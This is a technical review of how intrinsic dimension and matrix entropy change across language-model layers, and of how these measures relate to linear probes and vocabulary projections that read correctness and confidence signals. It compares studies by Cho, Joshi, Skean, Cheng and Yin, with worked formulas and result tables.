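# Representation compression and the emergence of confidence and truth signals in language models

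## What is measured: compression, confidence and truth inside a model

A large language model is a neural network that takes a text as input and predicts how it continues. It processes the text through a few dozen layers of computation, each of which represents the text as a set of long lists of numbers, called the model's internal representations. If these representations are viewed as points in space, they spread over many directions in some layers and concentrate in a few directions in others. Researchers call this concentration compression. From some layer on, a simple classifier given only these numbers can often detect whether an answer is correct, or estimate the model's confidence in it.

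It is an open question whether the two changes are related. Some researchers hold that the readable signal grows as the representations compress, and others that it is strongest where their dimension peaks. Still others argue that the signal's direction matters and dimension hardly does, that some measured compression is a by-product of a few very large numbers, or that models encode truth because training pushes them to compress text. Part of the disagreement is about terminology, since "compression" and "confidence" each refer to several measurements.

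Research on compression and research on truth signals began separately. Ansuini, Laio and colleagues (2019), in *Intrinsic dimension of data representations in deep neural networks*, studied networks that classify photographs and estimated how many coordinates are needed to describe the representations in each layer. The number rose in the early layers and then fell. In two standard families of image network, it peaked at 100 to 120 between 20 and 40 percent of the way through, and fell to between about 12 and 25 in the last hidden layer. An untrained network gave a nearly flat curve, so the rise and fall came from training. In 2023, *The geometry of hidden representations of large transformer models* reported a similar expansion and contraction in transformers, the architecture behind language models. It studied transformers that other groups had trained on protein sequences and images.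 The first truth probes date from the same year. *The Confidence Manifold* (Cho, Wu and colleagues, 2026) credits Azaria and Mitchell, and separately Burns and colleagues, with early evidence that a model's internal activations carry a signal about truth.

### From text to vectors

A language model first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector for each one. In Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta with 32 layers, every such vector has 4,096 entries. A layer does not replace the vector. It computes a correction and adds it:

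$$h^{(\ell+1)} = h^{(\ell)} + \text{attention output} + \text{MLP output}$$

Attention brings in information from other positions in the text, and the MLP (multilayer perceptron) then transforms each position separately. Both add their outputs to a running total at each position, called the residual stream. The residual stream is a vector with the same number of dimensions at every layer, which makes layers easier to compare than in image networks, where the width changes. To compare models of different sizes, researchers express a layer's depth as a percentage of all layers, so layer 16 of 32 and layer 24 of 48 are both at 50 percent.

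Most studies keep only the last token's vector, because it is the only one that can draw on the whole text. These models process text from left to right, so the vector at each position depends only on that token and the ones before it. In "The capital of Australia is", the vector at "capital" contains no information about "Australia", which comes later. The vector at "is" can draw on the whole phrase, and the model uses it to compute the next word. Keeping one vector per text is also practical, since ten thousand texts become ten thousand points.

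"The representation at layer 20" can still refer to more than one vector. *Geometry of Decision Making in Language Models* (Joshi, Bhatt and Modi, 2025) measured both the MLP's output before it is added to the residual stream and the residual stream afterwards, in every layer. Dimension peaked clearly in the MLP outputs but followed more gradual curves in the residual stream. Two papers can therefore report different curves for the same model and both be correct.

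### Intrinsic dimension: a cloud of many texts

A rolled-up sheet of paper occupies three dimensions, but its intrinsic dimension is two because two coordinates are enough to locate any point on it. Similarly, the last-token vectors of many texts form a cloud in a space of several thousand dimensions, and the cloud's intrinsic dimension is the number of coordinates needed to describe it locally.

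The usual estimators answer by counting neighbours. Around a point on a line, doubling the radius doubles the number of neighbours inside it; on a sheet it quadruples the number; in $m$ dimensions it multiplies the number by $2^m$. Levina and Bickel (2004), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Intrinsic Dimension*, turned this into a formula. Let $r_j$ be the distance from a point $x$ to its $j$-th nearest neighbour. With $k$ neighbours, the estimate at $x$ is

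$$\hat m = \left(\frac{\ln(r_k/r_1) + \ln(r_k/r_2) + \dots + \ln(r_k/r_{k-1})}{k-1}\right)^{-1}$$

Suppose the four nearest neighbours of a representation lie at distances 1, 1.2, 1.5 and 2. The natural logarithms of 2/1, 2/1.2 and 2/1.5 are 0.693, 0.511 and 0.288. Their mean is 0.497, and its inverse, 2.01, is the estimated dimension. This fits the neighbour counts, because doubling the radius from 1 to 2 raises the count from one to four, as it would for points spread evenly over a flat surface.

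The inverse at the end of the formula is essential. Joshi and colleagues print the formula without it, and their printed version gives 0.50 for this example and falls as the dimension rises, so code based on it will produce an upside-down curve. The omission is very likely a misprint, since the hump they report has the same shape that other groups get with the correct formula.

The estimate for a single point, called its local intrinsic dimension, is noisy. According to Levina and Bickel, its variance is roughly $m^2/(k-3)$, so the standard deviation is as large as the dimension with four neighbours, and still almost 5 with twenty neighbours and a true dimension of 20. Their variant that divides by $k-2$ instead of $k-1$, which corrects a bias in large samples, gives 1.34 for the four distances above. Averaging over thousands of points removes most of the scatter, and published curves over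 depth nearly always show such averages.

TwoNN, a widely used relative of this estimator, uses only each point's two nearest neighbours. In *Estimating the intrinsic dimension of datasets by a minimal neighborhood information*, Facco, d'Errico and colleagues (2017) compute the ratio of the second distance to the first for every point. The higher the dimension, the more these ratios cluster near 1, so the dimension can be estimated from how quickly large ratios become rare. To do this, one sorts the ratios, plots a transformed version of their cumulative distribution against their logarithm, and fits a straight line through the origin, whose slope is the estimate. The method assumes even density only as far as the second neighbour, which is a weaker assumption than methods with larger neighbourhoods make. Outliers can badly distort the fit. On a heavy-tailed test dataset of dimension 20,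 the slope was 6.05 with all points included and 22.16 after Facco and colleagues dropped the tenth of the points with the largest ratios. A later generalization, Gride, compares more distant neighbours, such as the second and fourth, and several language-model studies use it instead.

All these estimators underestimate the true dimension when it is high, because a finite sample leaves high-dimensional space almost empty. Ansuini and colleagues therefore treat values above about 20 as lower bounds. *A Survey of Dimension Estimation Methods* (2025) describes a field with many estimators but little guidance on how to use them reliably.

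Schulte and Rügamer (2026) raise a more serious objection in *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations*. Mathematicians define dimension in the limit of ever smaller neighbourhoods. A map that never stretches distances by more than a fixed factor cannot raise dimension in this sense, and Schulte and Rügamer argue that the layers of ordinary neural networks are such maps. If so, the true dimension can only stay the same or fall from one layer to the next. Yet the estimates rise in the early layers of nearly every network measured, including the three language models they tested. They also point out that a language model's vocabulary is finite, so its possible inputs form a set of separate points, which has dimension zero at every layer.

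The proof rules out reading the curves as a rise in dimension proper, but a rise in estimated dimension can still reflect a real change in the cloud. A ribbon a metre long and a hair wide looks like a line when measured between points a centimetre apart. If it is stretched a thousandfold across its width, it looks like a sheet at the same scale, although in the mathematical limit it had two dimensions all along. Estimates from real data always depend on the scale of measurement. Facco and colleagues made this point in 2017, describing the useful quantity as the number of "soft" directions, those in which the data vary appreciably.

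Schulte and Rügamer also looked for the cause of the rise. In the early layers, the distances to near and far neighbours grow by similar amounts, so their ratios shrink towards 1, which the formula converts into a high dimension. They suggest that the curves mostly track how widely variance spreads over straight directions in the space. However, Ansuini and colleagues had earlier found that in the last hidden layer of an image network, about 200 straight directions were needed to cover 90 percent of the variance, while TwoNN gave a dimension of about 18. The number of directions also followed much the same curve over depth before training as after it. The two groups used different measures of spread, which may explain the conflict, but whether dimension can be equated with linear spread remains unsettled.

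### Matrix entropy: the tokens of one text

Research on language models often uses "compression" for something else altogether. Take a single text of $T$ tokens and stack its token vectors at one layer into a matrix $X$ with $T$ rows. The singular values $\sigma_1 \geq \sigma_2 \geq \dots$ of this matrix measure how far the tokens extend along each of a set of perpendicular directions. Squared and divided by their total, they become shares $p_j$ that add up to 1, and matrix entropy is the ordinary entropy of those shares:

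$$H(X) = -\sum_j p_j \log p_j, \qquad p_j = \frac{\sigma_j^2}{\sum_i \sigma_i^2}$$

If four tokens spread evenly over four directions, each direction has a share of 0.25 and the entropy is 2 bits, the maximum for four tokens. If one direction holds 97 percent and the other three hold 1 percent each, the entropy is 0.24 bits. In *Layer by Layer*, Skean, Arefin and colleagues (2025) write the same quantity with the eigenvalues of $XX^\top$, which are the squared singular values. They treat it as one of a family of entropies and mostly use this one.

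The measure depends on the text as well as the model. Longer texts have higher entropy because more tokens leave more room for variety, so some papers normalize by length. In Pythia-410M, a small open model, texts with many repeated tokens had much lower entropy in the middle layers, while random tokens raised entropy in the first few layers.

On ordinary encyclopedia text, Skean and colleagues found that entropy dipped markedly in the middle layers of Pythia. It stayed high throughout BERT, an older model that processes a sentence in both directions at once. They attributed the dip to left-to-right training, and an image model that predicts image patches in sequence also showed one. In *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) report that the fall typically starts within the first six layers. They attribute it to massive activations,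 which are values thousands of times larger than normal in the first token's vector. The newer Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct also has a valley. According to *Surfing the Activation Wave* (2026), its matrix entropy starts high, drops sharply and climbs again to a peak around layer 27 of 32.

### Why the two can move apart

Intrinsic dimension, as most studies use it, describes the arrangement of a set of texts, with one point for each text. Matrix entropy usually describes the arrangement of the tokens within a single text. A model could compress the tokens of each text into a few dominant directions and still keep the texts well apart. It could also place the last tokens of all texts close together while the tokens within each text remain varied.

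Measurements of Pythia-6.9B hint that the two curves diverge in practice. Schulte and Rügamer found that its estimated dimension over texts rises in the early layers, while Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues found that its entropy over tokens collapses early on. The two papers used different kinds of text, encyclopedia passages in one and school mathematics problems in the other, so the comparison gives little information about the size of the gap.

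The difference seems to depend more on which vectors make up the cloud than on which formula is applied to them. Schulte and Rügamer also computed an entropy over the last-token vectors of many texts, and its curve closely followed that of estimated dimension, rising in the early layers and falling in the later ones. Skean and colleagues make the same distinction between two kinds of entropy. Their "prompt entropy" covers the tokens of one text, while their "dataset entropy" covers many texts, each represented by the average of its token vectors. They prove that, under certain conditions, very low prompt entropy slows the growth of dataset entropy. That result applies to averages over all of a text's tokens, including the first, whereas a cloud of last tokens excludes the first token's vector.

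The formulas can give conflicting results even for the same cloud of points. Levina and Bickel generated a five-dimensional cloud and stretched it along one direction, and the estimated dimension stayed near 5 until the cloud was almost a line. Entropy falls much sooner. When the coordinates have a correlation of 0.5, one direction holds 60 percent of the variance and the entropy drops from 2.32 to 1.77 bits. The claim that "representations compress in the middle layers" therefore means little unless the reader knows which quantity fell and over which set of points.

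### Linear probes, AUC and calibration

To find out whether a layer carries information about correctness, researchers collect representations with known labels and fit a linear probe. The probe multiplies each entry of the vector $h$ by a weight, adds the results and turns the sum into a number between 0 and 1:

$$P(\text{correct} \mid h) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot h + b)}}$$

The weights $w$ form a direction in the representation space, and the probe measures how far a vector lies along it. Repeating the fit at every layer shows how well the probe performs at each depth. Researchers keep the probe simple because a powerful classifier might work out the answer itself. If a weighted sum succeeds, the layer already has the information laid out along one direction. The test does not show that later layers use that direction, and a probe can also succeed by detecting another property that correlates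 with the label.

The labels usually come from answers that the experimenter supplies. The experimenter feeds the model a question with a correct answer attached, then the same question with an incorrect answer, and records the vector at the last token each time. These measurements are called teacher-forced because the model wrote neither answer. Using such pairs holds the topic constant, but it also means that the probe learns from sentences the model might never produce. Cho and colleagues use this method and leave applying the probe to freely written answers to later research. Studies also differ in the token position they measure. Joshi and colleagues measured dimension at the last token of a multiple-choice question, just before the model names an option. The text does not yet contain an answer at that point, so their dimension curve and a teacher-forced correctness curve describe different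 moments.

Papers mostly report a probe's success as AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This is the chance that the probe scores a random correct case above a random incorrect one. Suppose three correct answers score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and two incorrect ones score 0.6 and 0.2. The correct answer scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUC is 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1. The AUC is a fair measure only if the test questions are new to the probe, so careful studies keep all versions of a question in the same set, either training or test.

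AUC depends only on the order of the scores, while calibration depends on their size. Scores are calibrated if, for example, about 80 percent of the answers given a score of 80 percent are correct. Either property can occur without the other. A model that is right 60 percent of the time and assigns 60 percent to every answer is perfectly calibrated, but its AUC is 0.5 because right and wrong answers get the same score. Dividing all the scores in the five-answer example by ten leaves the AUC at 0.83 but ruins the calibration. A finding that "the confidence signal improves with depth" can refer to either property.

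### Reading a middle layer through the vocabulary

A second way to inspect a layer needs no labels. At the end of its computation the model rescales the last residual-stream vector, multiplies it by a matrix $W_U$ with one row for every token in the vocabulary, and converts the results into probabilities. Nothing prevents an experimenter from applying the same steps to a vector from the middle of the network:

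$$p^{(\ell)} = \text{softmax}\left(W_U \cdot \text{norm}(h^{(\ell)})\right)$$

The logit lens, named in a 2020 blog post, projects the hidden state at layer $\ell$ onto the vocabulary to give the prediction the model would make if it stopped there. For a question about Australia's capital, it can show the layer at which "Canberra" overtakes "Sydney", if it does. The method assumes that middle layers represent information in the same way as the last layer. If they do not, the lens returns nonsense even where the information is present, so a late answer in the lens does not prove that the information arrived late. The tuned lens, introduced in 2023, addresses this by applying a small correction, fitted separately for each layer, before the projection. Joshi and colleagues use vocabulary projection to decide when a model has settled on an option in a multiple-choice question.

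A linear probe uses labelled examples to test whether any direction in a model's internal vectors separates right from wrong. Projecting the same vectors onto the vocabulary instead shows which word each vector gives the highest score.

### Four things called "confidence"

Output confidence is the probability the model assigns to its answer, or some measure computed from its output distribution. The raw probability is flawed because it drops when the same answer can be phrased in several ways, even if the model's answers all mean the same thing. Semantic entropy addresses this by sampling several answers, grouping them by meaning and computing the entropy over the groups. P(True) is the probability that the model replies "True" when given a proposed answer and asked whether it is true.

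Verbalized confidence is what the model writes when someone asks how sure it is, such as "about 90 percent" or "fairly certain". This is generated text and may not match the model's underlying probabilities. A probe estimates correctness from the residual stream, using labels that a person supplied, and its estimate is not part of the model's output. Truth is a property of the statement rather than of the model.

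Cho and colleagues open with the misconception that Australia's capital is Sydney (it is Canberra), which shows how the four measurements can differ. The values below are invented for a model that answers "Sydney", but they are possible.

| Quantity | Where it comes from | Value for "Sydney" |
|---|---|---|
| Output confidence | the model's output distribution | 0.8 |
| Verbalized confidence | the model's reply when asked how sure it is | "90 percent" |
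| Probe's estimate of correctness | a linear probe on one layer | 0.2 |
| Truth | the world | false |

This model is confident and wrong, and neither its output nor its own report indicates the error. A well-calibrated model could make the same mistake, since it is still wrong on one in five of the answers to which it gives 80 percent, and those may well include widespread misconceptions. The low probe value would mean that a middle layer separates this answer from correct ones although the output does not. It would not show that the model "knows" the capital in any fuller sense, because the probe may have picked up something that merely tends to accompany wrong answers.

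Correctness and truth also differ, though less obviously. An answer is labeled correct if it matches the dataset's answer key. The key matches the facts for questions about capital cities, but when a question is vague or disputed, or the key contains a mistake, a probe trained on these labels can only learn which answers the key counts as correct.

Papers use "confidence" in different senses. Cho and colleagues define it as the model's internal representation of correctness and explicitly exclude uncertainty at the output. Joshi and colleagues use vocabulary projection to identify confident predictions, so they mean a form of output confidence read at an earlier layer. For the Sydney answer, confidence in Cho's sense could be low at the same layer where confidence in Joshi's sense is high.

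## The view that the signal grows as representations compress

The simplest of the five views is that a model's correctness signal becomes readable because its representations lose dimensions. The vectors in early layers vary with the wording, length and topic of the text, among other things. Later layers discard much of this variation, which makes the difference between correct and incorrect answers easier to pick out. The evidence is mainly plots showing that dimension falls over the layers while a probe, or the model's own provisional answer, improves.

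### How discarding variation could help a probe

Suppose that correct and incorrect answers form two clouds of points, and that a probe scores each point by its position along one direction. If both clouds have a normal (bell-shaped) spread $\sigma$ along that direction and their centres lie a distance $\delta$ apart, then

$$\text{AUC} = \Phi\left(\frac{\delta}{\sigma\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below $z$. When the centres are one spread apart, the AUC is 0.76. If a later layer halves the spread and leaves the centres where they are, the AUC rises to 0.92.

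Irrelevant variation can also lie in other directions. A probe with unlimited labelled examples would learn to ignore it, so removing it would not change the AUC. But real probes have few examples. TruthfulQA, a widely used test of common misconceptions, has 817 questions, while a vector in Llama-3.1-8B has 4,096 entries. The probe therefore partly fits chance patterns, and there are fewer of these when the data occupy fewer directions. In that case compression makes the signal easier for researchers to find, although the model encodes no more about correctness.

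A layer can only add to the residual stream. To remove variation, it has to add the opposite of that variation, or add something so large that the variation becomes small by comparison once the model rescales the vector. Either operation helps a probe only if it preserves the difference between correct and incorrect answers. A falling dimension does not guarantee this, since a layer that erased that difference could also lower the dimension.

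### Falling dimension and rising AUC

The most direct evidence comes from Cho and colleagues, who studied eleven models from five families, with 124 million to 14 billion parameters. They measured two quantities across the layers of the residual stream, using teacher-forced answers to the TruthfulQA questions. The first was intrinsic dimension, which they estimated without labels using Levina and Bickel's formula, averaged over neighbourhoods of 5 to 20 points. The second was the AUC of a linear probe on new questions.

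The dimension of the representations peaked at 10 to 20 percent depth, then fell from 20–55 in the early layers to 8–12 at the layer where the probe did best. The models also became more alike, with the standard deviation between them on a normalized scale falling from 0.28 in the early layers to 0.11 in the late ones. Different companies trained these models on different data, so the shared pattern is unlikely to be the result of one design.

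Cho and colleagues give detailed figures for three sizes of GPT-2, a family of models that OpenAI released in 2019:

| Model and measure | 0% depth | 25% depth | 50% depth | 75% depth | 100% depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, AUC | 0.632 | 0.648 | 0.704 | 0.670 | 0.772 |
| GPT-2, dimension | 24.3 | 18.7 | 14.2 | 11.5 | 8.9 |
| GPT-2-Medium, AUC | 0.614 | 0.652 | 0.691 | 0.738 | 0.799 |
| GPT-2-Medium, dimension | 32.1 | 24.6 | 18.3 | 12.1 | 8.3 |
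| GPT-2-Large, AUC | 0.598 | 0.661 | 0.722 | 0.768 | 0.812 |
| GPT-2-Large, dimension | 41.2 | 28.9 | 21.4 | 14.7 | 11.8 |

In the two larger models, AUC rises each time dimension falls. Over the full depth, dimension falls by 63 to 74 percent, more than the 40 to 60 percent that Cho and colleagues report for the eleven models as a group. Dimension appears to fall from the start because none of the table's five depths lies between 10 and 20 percent, where the early peak occurs.

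Cho and colleagues call the rise in AUC monotonic in all three models, but in GPT-2, the smallest, AUC drops from 0.704 to 0.670 between 50 and 75 percent depth while dimension keeps falling. They do not comment on the drop. It may be noise, because GPT-2's AUC at its best layer has a standard deviation of 0.04 across the five rounds of testing. But the rise from 0.632 to 0.648 in the first quarter of the network is even smaller, so it may be noise too.

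Dimension and AUC also change at different rates. In the first quarter of GPT-2's depth, its representations lose 5.6 dimensions and AUC rises by only 0.016. In the last quarter, they lose 2.6 dimensions and AUC rises by 0.102. Even if compression drives the signal in this model, the amount of compression does not determine the size of the gain.

### Three phases of the probe's direction

Because the residual stream has the same coordinates in every layer, researchers can compare the directions that probes find at different depths. Cho and colleagues trained a separate probe at each layer and measured how similar the weights were. A similarity of 1 would mean that two layers share the same direction. Averaged over the models, the results fall into three blocks:

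- From 0 to 30 percent depth, the directions have little in common with those of later layers, with a mean similarity of 0.18. Cho and colleagues attribute this to the processing of individual tokens.
- From 30 to 70 percent, the direction turns gradually, and the mean similarity within the block is 0.58. They describe this as the phase in which the model integrates meaning.
- From 70 to 100 percent, the direction is nearly stable, with a mean similarity of 0.81. They interpret this as a settled encoding of confidence.

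In the GPT-2 models the boundaries come earlier, at about 25 and 60 percent.

These phases are consistent with the compression view, since the direction stabilises as the representations become less spread out. Some stability is expected anyway, because neighbouring layers have similar residual-stream vectors.

A stable direction also may not be the one that separates answers best. Cho and colleagues conclude that the signal becomes linearly available only in the late phase, but their list of best layers contradicts this. In six of the eight models with at least a billion parameters, the probe did best between 46 and 69 percent depth, where its direction was still turning. The best layer was in the late phase only for the other two, Qwen2-7B and Mistral-7B, and for the three GPT-2 models, where it was at the very end.

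### When a multiple-choice answer settles

Joshi and colleagues asked at which layer a model's own prediction becomes correct, whereas a probe measures what a researcher can extract with labels. They tested 28 open models, with 14 million to 13 billion parameters, mostly on ten sets of multiple-choice questions about grammar, news topics, sentiment, exam subjects, and cause and effect. In a typical question, a woman betrays her friend, and the model must choose whether the friend is more likely to send her a greeting card or cut off contact. The order of the options varies so that a preference for one letter isn't mistaken for knowledge.

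The last-token vectors of all the questions in a set form a cloud of 872 to 7,600 points at each layer. Joshi and colleagues estimated the cloud's dimension in four ways. Two used Levina and Bickel's formula on 12 to 24 neighbours, one averaging over points with an ordinary mean and the other with a harmonic mean. The third used TwoNN, after dropping the 10% of points with the largest distance ratios, and the fourth used Gride to compare the distances to the 20th and 40th neighbours. All four gave similar curves, so the result is unlikely to be an artefact of one estimator, although they all rely on ratios of neighbour distances and would share any flaw in that approach.

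Joshi and colleagues projected the residual stream onto the vocabulary at every layer and counted how often the correct letter ranked first, to find where the answer settles. On COPA, the dataset with the question about the betrayed friend, the dimension of the MLP outputs peaked sharply, and accuracy jumped as the dimension fell. On MMLU, a large collection of exam questions, the steepest rise in accuracy always followed the peak in dimension. They infer that the model compresses information just before committing to an answer.

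However, the dimension and accuracy curves describe different vectors. Accuracy was measured from the residual stream, where dimension changes gradually, while the clear hump in dimension is in the MLP outputs. Joshi and colleagues regard an MLP output as a targeted correction and the residual stream as the accumulated state. On that reading, the corrections become less varied around the layers where the accumulated state starts to give the right letter. Cho and colleagues took both of their curves from the residual stream. The jump in accuracy also marks only the latest layer at which the answer could have appeared, because vocabulary projection can miss information that a probe would detect.

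If models that cannot do a task lacked the hump, it would be hard to dismiss the hump as a general property of transformers. Joshi and colleagues report that it appears only where accuracy rises well above guessing. But in their appendix they describe a hump in all their experiments on real-world datasets, and many of those experiments involved models at chance level, such as GPT-2, which scored 25 percent on news questions with four options. The evidence from such models is therefore inconclusive.

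The results also vary by task. On the science and technology part of MMLU, accuracy climbed steadily with no prominent compression phase. In a separate experiment, Pythia models completed sums without answer options. In the larger models, accuracy began to rise just after the residual stream's dimension reached a low point rather than a peak. This partly fits the compression view, since correct answers appeared where the representations were most compressed, but accuracy then grew as the dimension rose again. Joshi and colleagues describe the link between compression and decisiveness as correlational.

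### Adding examples and comparing models

Researchers can also vary the prompt to test whether dimension and accuracy change together. Joshi and colleagues placed solved examples before the question (few-shot prompting). Across the 28 models, the dimension of the last layer's MLP output was lower with more examples. In models that performed well, dimension also peaked earlier and then fell more steeply.

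The arithmetic task used up to 50 examples and Pythia models from 410 million to 6.9 billion parameters. Accuracy mostly improved as final-layer dimension fell, especially in the larger models. The 2.8-billion-parameter model was an exception, and in the smaller models accuracy began to decline after a certain number of examples.

This is stronger evidence than a curve over depth, because the same model becomes more compressed and more accurate when the prompt changes. But the examples also show the model what kind of answer to give, and they make the prompts more alike. If the same examples precede every question, the last-token vectors share more context, which could lower the dimension whether or not the model answers better.

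Comparisons between models give weaker support. Among the Llama models, lower final-layer dimension correlated with higher accuracy on all nine datasets that Joshi and colleagues examined, but the correlation ranged from −0.02 to −0.72. When they included every model that beat guessing, it ranged from −0.81 to +0.25. It was close to zero or positive on the four parts of MMLU, but stayed at −0.66 or below on both sentiment datasets and one set of questions about causes, so their summary that the correlation disappears is too strong.

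A model that is guessing can also have a low dimension. On COPA, GPT-2 had a final-layer dimension of 15.4 and answered 49 percent of questions correctly, about chance level, while Mistral-7B had a dimension of 27.7 and answered 80 percent correctly.

### Why the middle layers are often the most useful

If compression makes relevant information easier to read, it should also help with tasks other than judging correctness. Skean and colleagues used the vectors from every layer of several models as summaries of texts in 32 classification, grouping and ranking tasks. The models included Pythia, Llama 3, BERT and Mamba, which carries a running state through the text instead of using attention. In nearly every task, some intermediate layer did better than the last one. The average gain ranged from 2 to 16 percent, and the best layer was often near the middle.

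To explain this, they compared layers on seven measures. Three measure how spread out the vectors are: matrix entropy within a text, matrix entropy across texts, and effective rank, which is roughly the number of directions in use. The fourth, curvature, is the average angle by which the path through successive token vectors turns. The other three test whether a text keeps nearly the same representation after small changes such as swapped characters.

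Skean and colleagues argue that the middle layers keep enough information to tell texts apart while discarding low-level noise. They think the last layer can become too specialized in predicting the next token.

This extends the compression view beyond correctness and beyond transformers, but it also changes the claim. If the best layers strike a balance, further compression will eventually do harm. Skean and colleagues support this with an inequality about InfoNCE, a loss that measures how well an altered text can be matched to another altered version of the same text among $N$ candidates:

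$$\log N - \text{InfoNCE} \leq I(X;Z) \leq H(Z)$$

Here $I(X;Z)$ is the information that the representation $Z$ carries about the text $X$, and $H(Z)$ is the entropy of the representations. With 1,024 texts, $\log N$ is 10 bits, so perfect matching, with a loss of zero, requires $H(Z)$ to be at least 10 bits. A model that compressed its representations below 10 bits could no longer distinguish all the texts.

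The inequality holds for ordinary entropy, but Skean and colleagues interpret it as matrix entropy across texts, and the two can differ widely. A thousand points on a circle can all be distinguishable, yet their matrix entropy cannot exceed 1 bit because a circle spans only two directions. The inequality therefore sets no firm limit on how far a model can compress its texts geometrically.

Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues attribute the separate drop in matrix entropy within a text to a few very large values, not to the selective removal of noise. The 32 tasks test topic and similarity rather than truth. Their results make it plausible that intermediate layers present many kinds of information in usable form, but don't show whether the same is true of correctness.

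### After the best layer

In Llama-3.1-8B, the probe's AUC rises from 0.59 in the first layer to 0.92 at layer 16 of 32, then declines to 0.87 by the last layer. Cho and colleagues report that dimension falls from the early to the late layers across their models. If Llama-3.1-8B follows that pattern, its signal weakens through the second half of the network while compression continues.

The idea of a balance could explain this. In these experiments, the researchers take their measurement after the answer is complete, when the model only has to predict the next token, which may be just a full stop. Preserving the difference between a correct and an incorrect answer does little to help that prediction. But the same reasoning should apply to the GPT-2 models, and in those the probe does best at the end.

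Mistral-7B departs from the pattern in another way, as its dimension grows from 25 at layer 25 of 32 to more than 80 in layers 30 to 32. The probe does best at layer 23, with an AUC of 0.92, and does not improve with the later expansion. Cho and colleagues suggest that Mistral spreads its representations out again to prepare for projecting them onto the vocabulary. They conclude that the confidence signal forms in the middle layers and that the expansion helps produce output.

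That explanation is compatible with the compression view, because the signal peaks before the dimension rises. But Cho and colleagues did not test it, and it does not explain why the other models, which also project onto a vocabulary, show no comparable expansion. The dimension at Mistral's best layer, layer 23, is also a problem for the compression view. Cho and colleagues do not report it, but they place the expansion after layer 25, so it was probably still around 25. That is at least twice the 8 to 12 that they report for the best layers of all five families, yet Mistral's probe did about as well there as the probes of the other large models. Across all layers and models, the correlation between dimension and AUC is −0.43, and Cho and colleagues conclude that dimension matters less than direction.

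## The view that the signal is strongest where dimension peaks

In most language models, the estimated dimension rises before the fall that the compression view starts from. On the opposing view, the layers around the peak matter most, because by then the model has replaced the wording of a text with a description of its content. That description takes many coordinates, and information about correctness is easiest to read at the peak or shortly afterwards.

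### A peak that appears with training

In *Emergence of a High-Dimensional Abstraction Phase in Language Transformers*, Cheng, Doimo and colleagues (2024) looked for the peak in five models: Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B, Pythia-6.9B, OLMo-7B and OPT-6.7B. All have 32 layers and 4,096 entries per vector. They took passages of about 20 words from novels, encyclopedia articles and a mixed collection of web and book text. At every layer, they recorded the last token's vector from the residual stream for each passage, then used Gride to estimate the dimension of sets of 10,000 of these vectors. Such estimates depend on scale, so they varied the number of neighbours and chose a range where the result barely changed.

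In four of the five models, the high-dimensional phase began around layer 6 or 7 and was mostly over by layer 20. In OPT, it ran from about layer 17 to layer 23. All five models also had a second peak near the output, but it was as high as the first only in OLMo.

Shuffling the words of the same texts, which keeps the vocabulary but destroys grammar and meaning, kept the dimension low throughout the network. Random word order allows more combinations than ordinary prose, so the peak doesn't simply reflect varied input. Untrained models had no peak. In Pythia, whose developers published snapshots from different stages of training, the dimension grew and the peak became sharper as training went on.

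Cheng and colleagues also found that passages that were nearest neighbours at the peak were often far apart in the first layer, so the model had regrouped them by something other than their surface form. Different models grouped the passages in similar ways at their peaks. As the dimension rose, small neural networks trained on each layer's vectors became worse at recovering a sentence's length or which words it contained. They became better at detecting two swapped words, two clauses in an implausible order, or a noun or verb replaced at random. Accuracy on these last three tasks generally levelled off within the peak. In OPT, the peak came about ten layers later, and accuracy levelled off later too.

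The accuracy of linear classifiers for the sentiment of film reviews and the toxicity of online comments also plateaued within the dimension peak. It mostly stayed high in later layers as the dimension fell, so the peak marks the change from poor to fair performance rather than a maximum. A supporter of the compression view could accept all of these results and add that the later fall in dimension does not reduce accuracy. None of the tasks concerned truth, and a false sentence can still be grammatical and coherent.

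Across the 15 combinations of model and text collection, an earlier peak went with better next-word prediction (the rank correlation between the layer where the peak began and average next-word surprisal was 0.65). A higher peak also went with better prediction, but that correlation was weaker and could be due to chance. The 15 combinations include only five models, and OPT, whose peak comes late, may account for much of the pattern.

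*The geometry of hidden representations of large transformer models*, an earlier study of protein and image transformers, found the richest semantic information in the low-dimensional layers after the peak. Cheng and colleagues attribute part of the disagreement to method. The earlier study averaged all of an input's token vectors and classified inputs by their nearest neighbours, whereas Cheng and colleagues used the last token's vector and trained classifiers.

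### Scoring one answer by its local dimension

*Characterizing Truthfulness in Large Language Model Generations with Local Intrinsic Dimension* (Yin, Srinivasa and Chang, 2024) was an early attempt to link dimension directly to truthfulness. At the time, researchers mostly tried to detect wrong answers by examining the model's output probabilities, asking the model how sure it was, or training a classifier on its internal vectors. Yin and colleagues instead scored each answer by the local intrinsic dimension of its representation, which requires no labels.

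They had Meta's Llama-2 answer 2,000 questions from a dataset and recorded the vector at the last token of each answer. For each answer, they found the 500 nearest vectors from the other answers and applied Levina and Bickel's formula to the distances. They treated a high dimension estimate as a sign that the answer was wrong. A refined version corrects for uneven density by repeating the estimate with different numbers of neighbours, fitting a curve to the results, and extrapolating to a neighbourhood of size zero.

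The score needs 500 neighbours because dimension estimates from far fewer are too noisy. On TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, the average dimension was 9.4 for correct answers and 12.4 for incorrect ones. By Levina and Bickel's variance formula, an estimate for a single point with a true dimension of 12 has a standard deviation of about 2.9 with 20 neighbours, nearly as large as the gap between those averages. With 500 neighbours it falls to about 0.5. However, 500 answers are a quarter of the dataset, so the estimate is hardly local. Detection kept improving as the number of neighbours approached the size of the whole dataset, which suggests that the score depends on where an answer lies relative to all the others rather than on the geometry of its immediate surroundings.

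Yin and colleagues attribute the difference to where the text comes from. They argue that a correct answer resembles ordinary human language and so continues the prompt naturally, while an invented one mixes the human text of the prompt with the model's own distribution. To test this, they gave the model the first part of a correct answer and let it finish. For example, when asked who starred in the Flint films and given "James", the model continued with "Garner" instead of "Coburn". In all five printed examples, the mixed answer had a higher dimension at its last token than either the correct answer or the model's unaided one. These results fit the explanation, but five examples are too few to confirm it.

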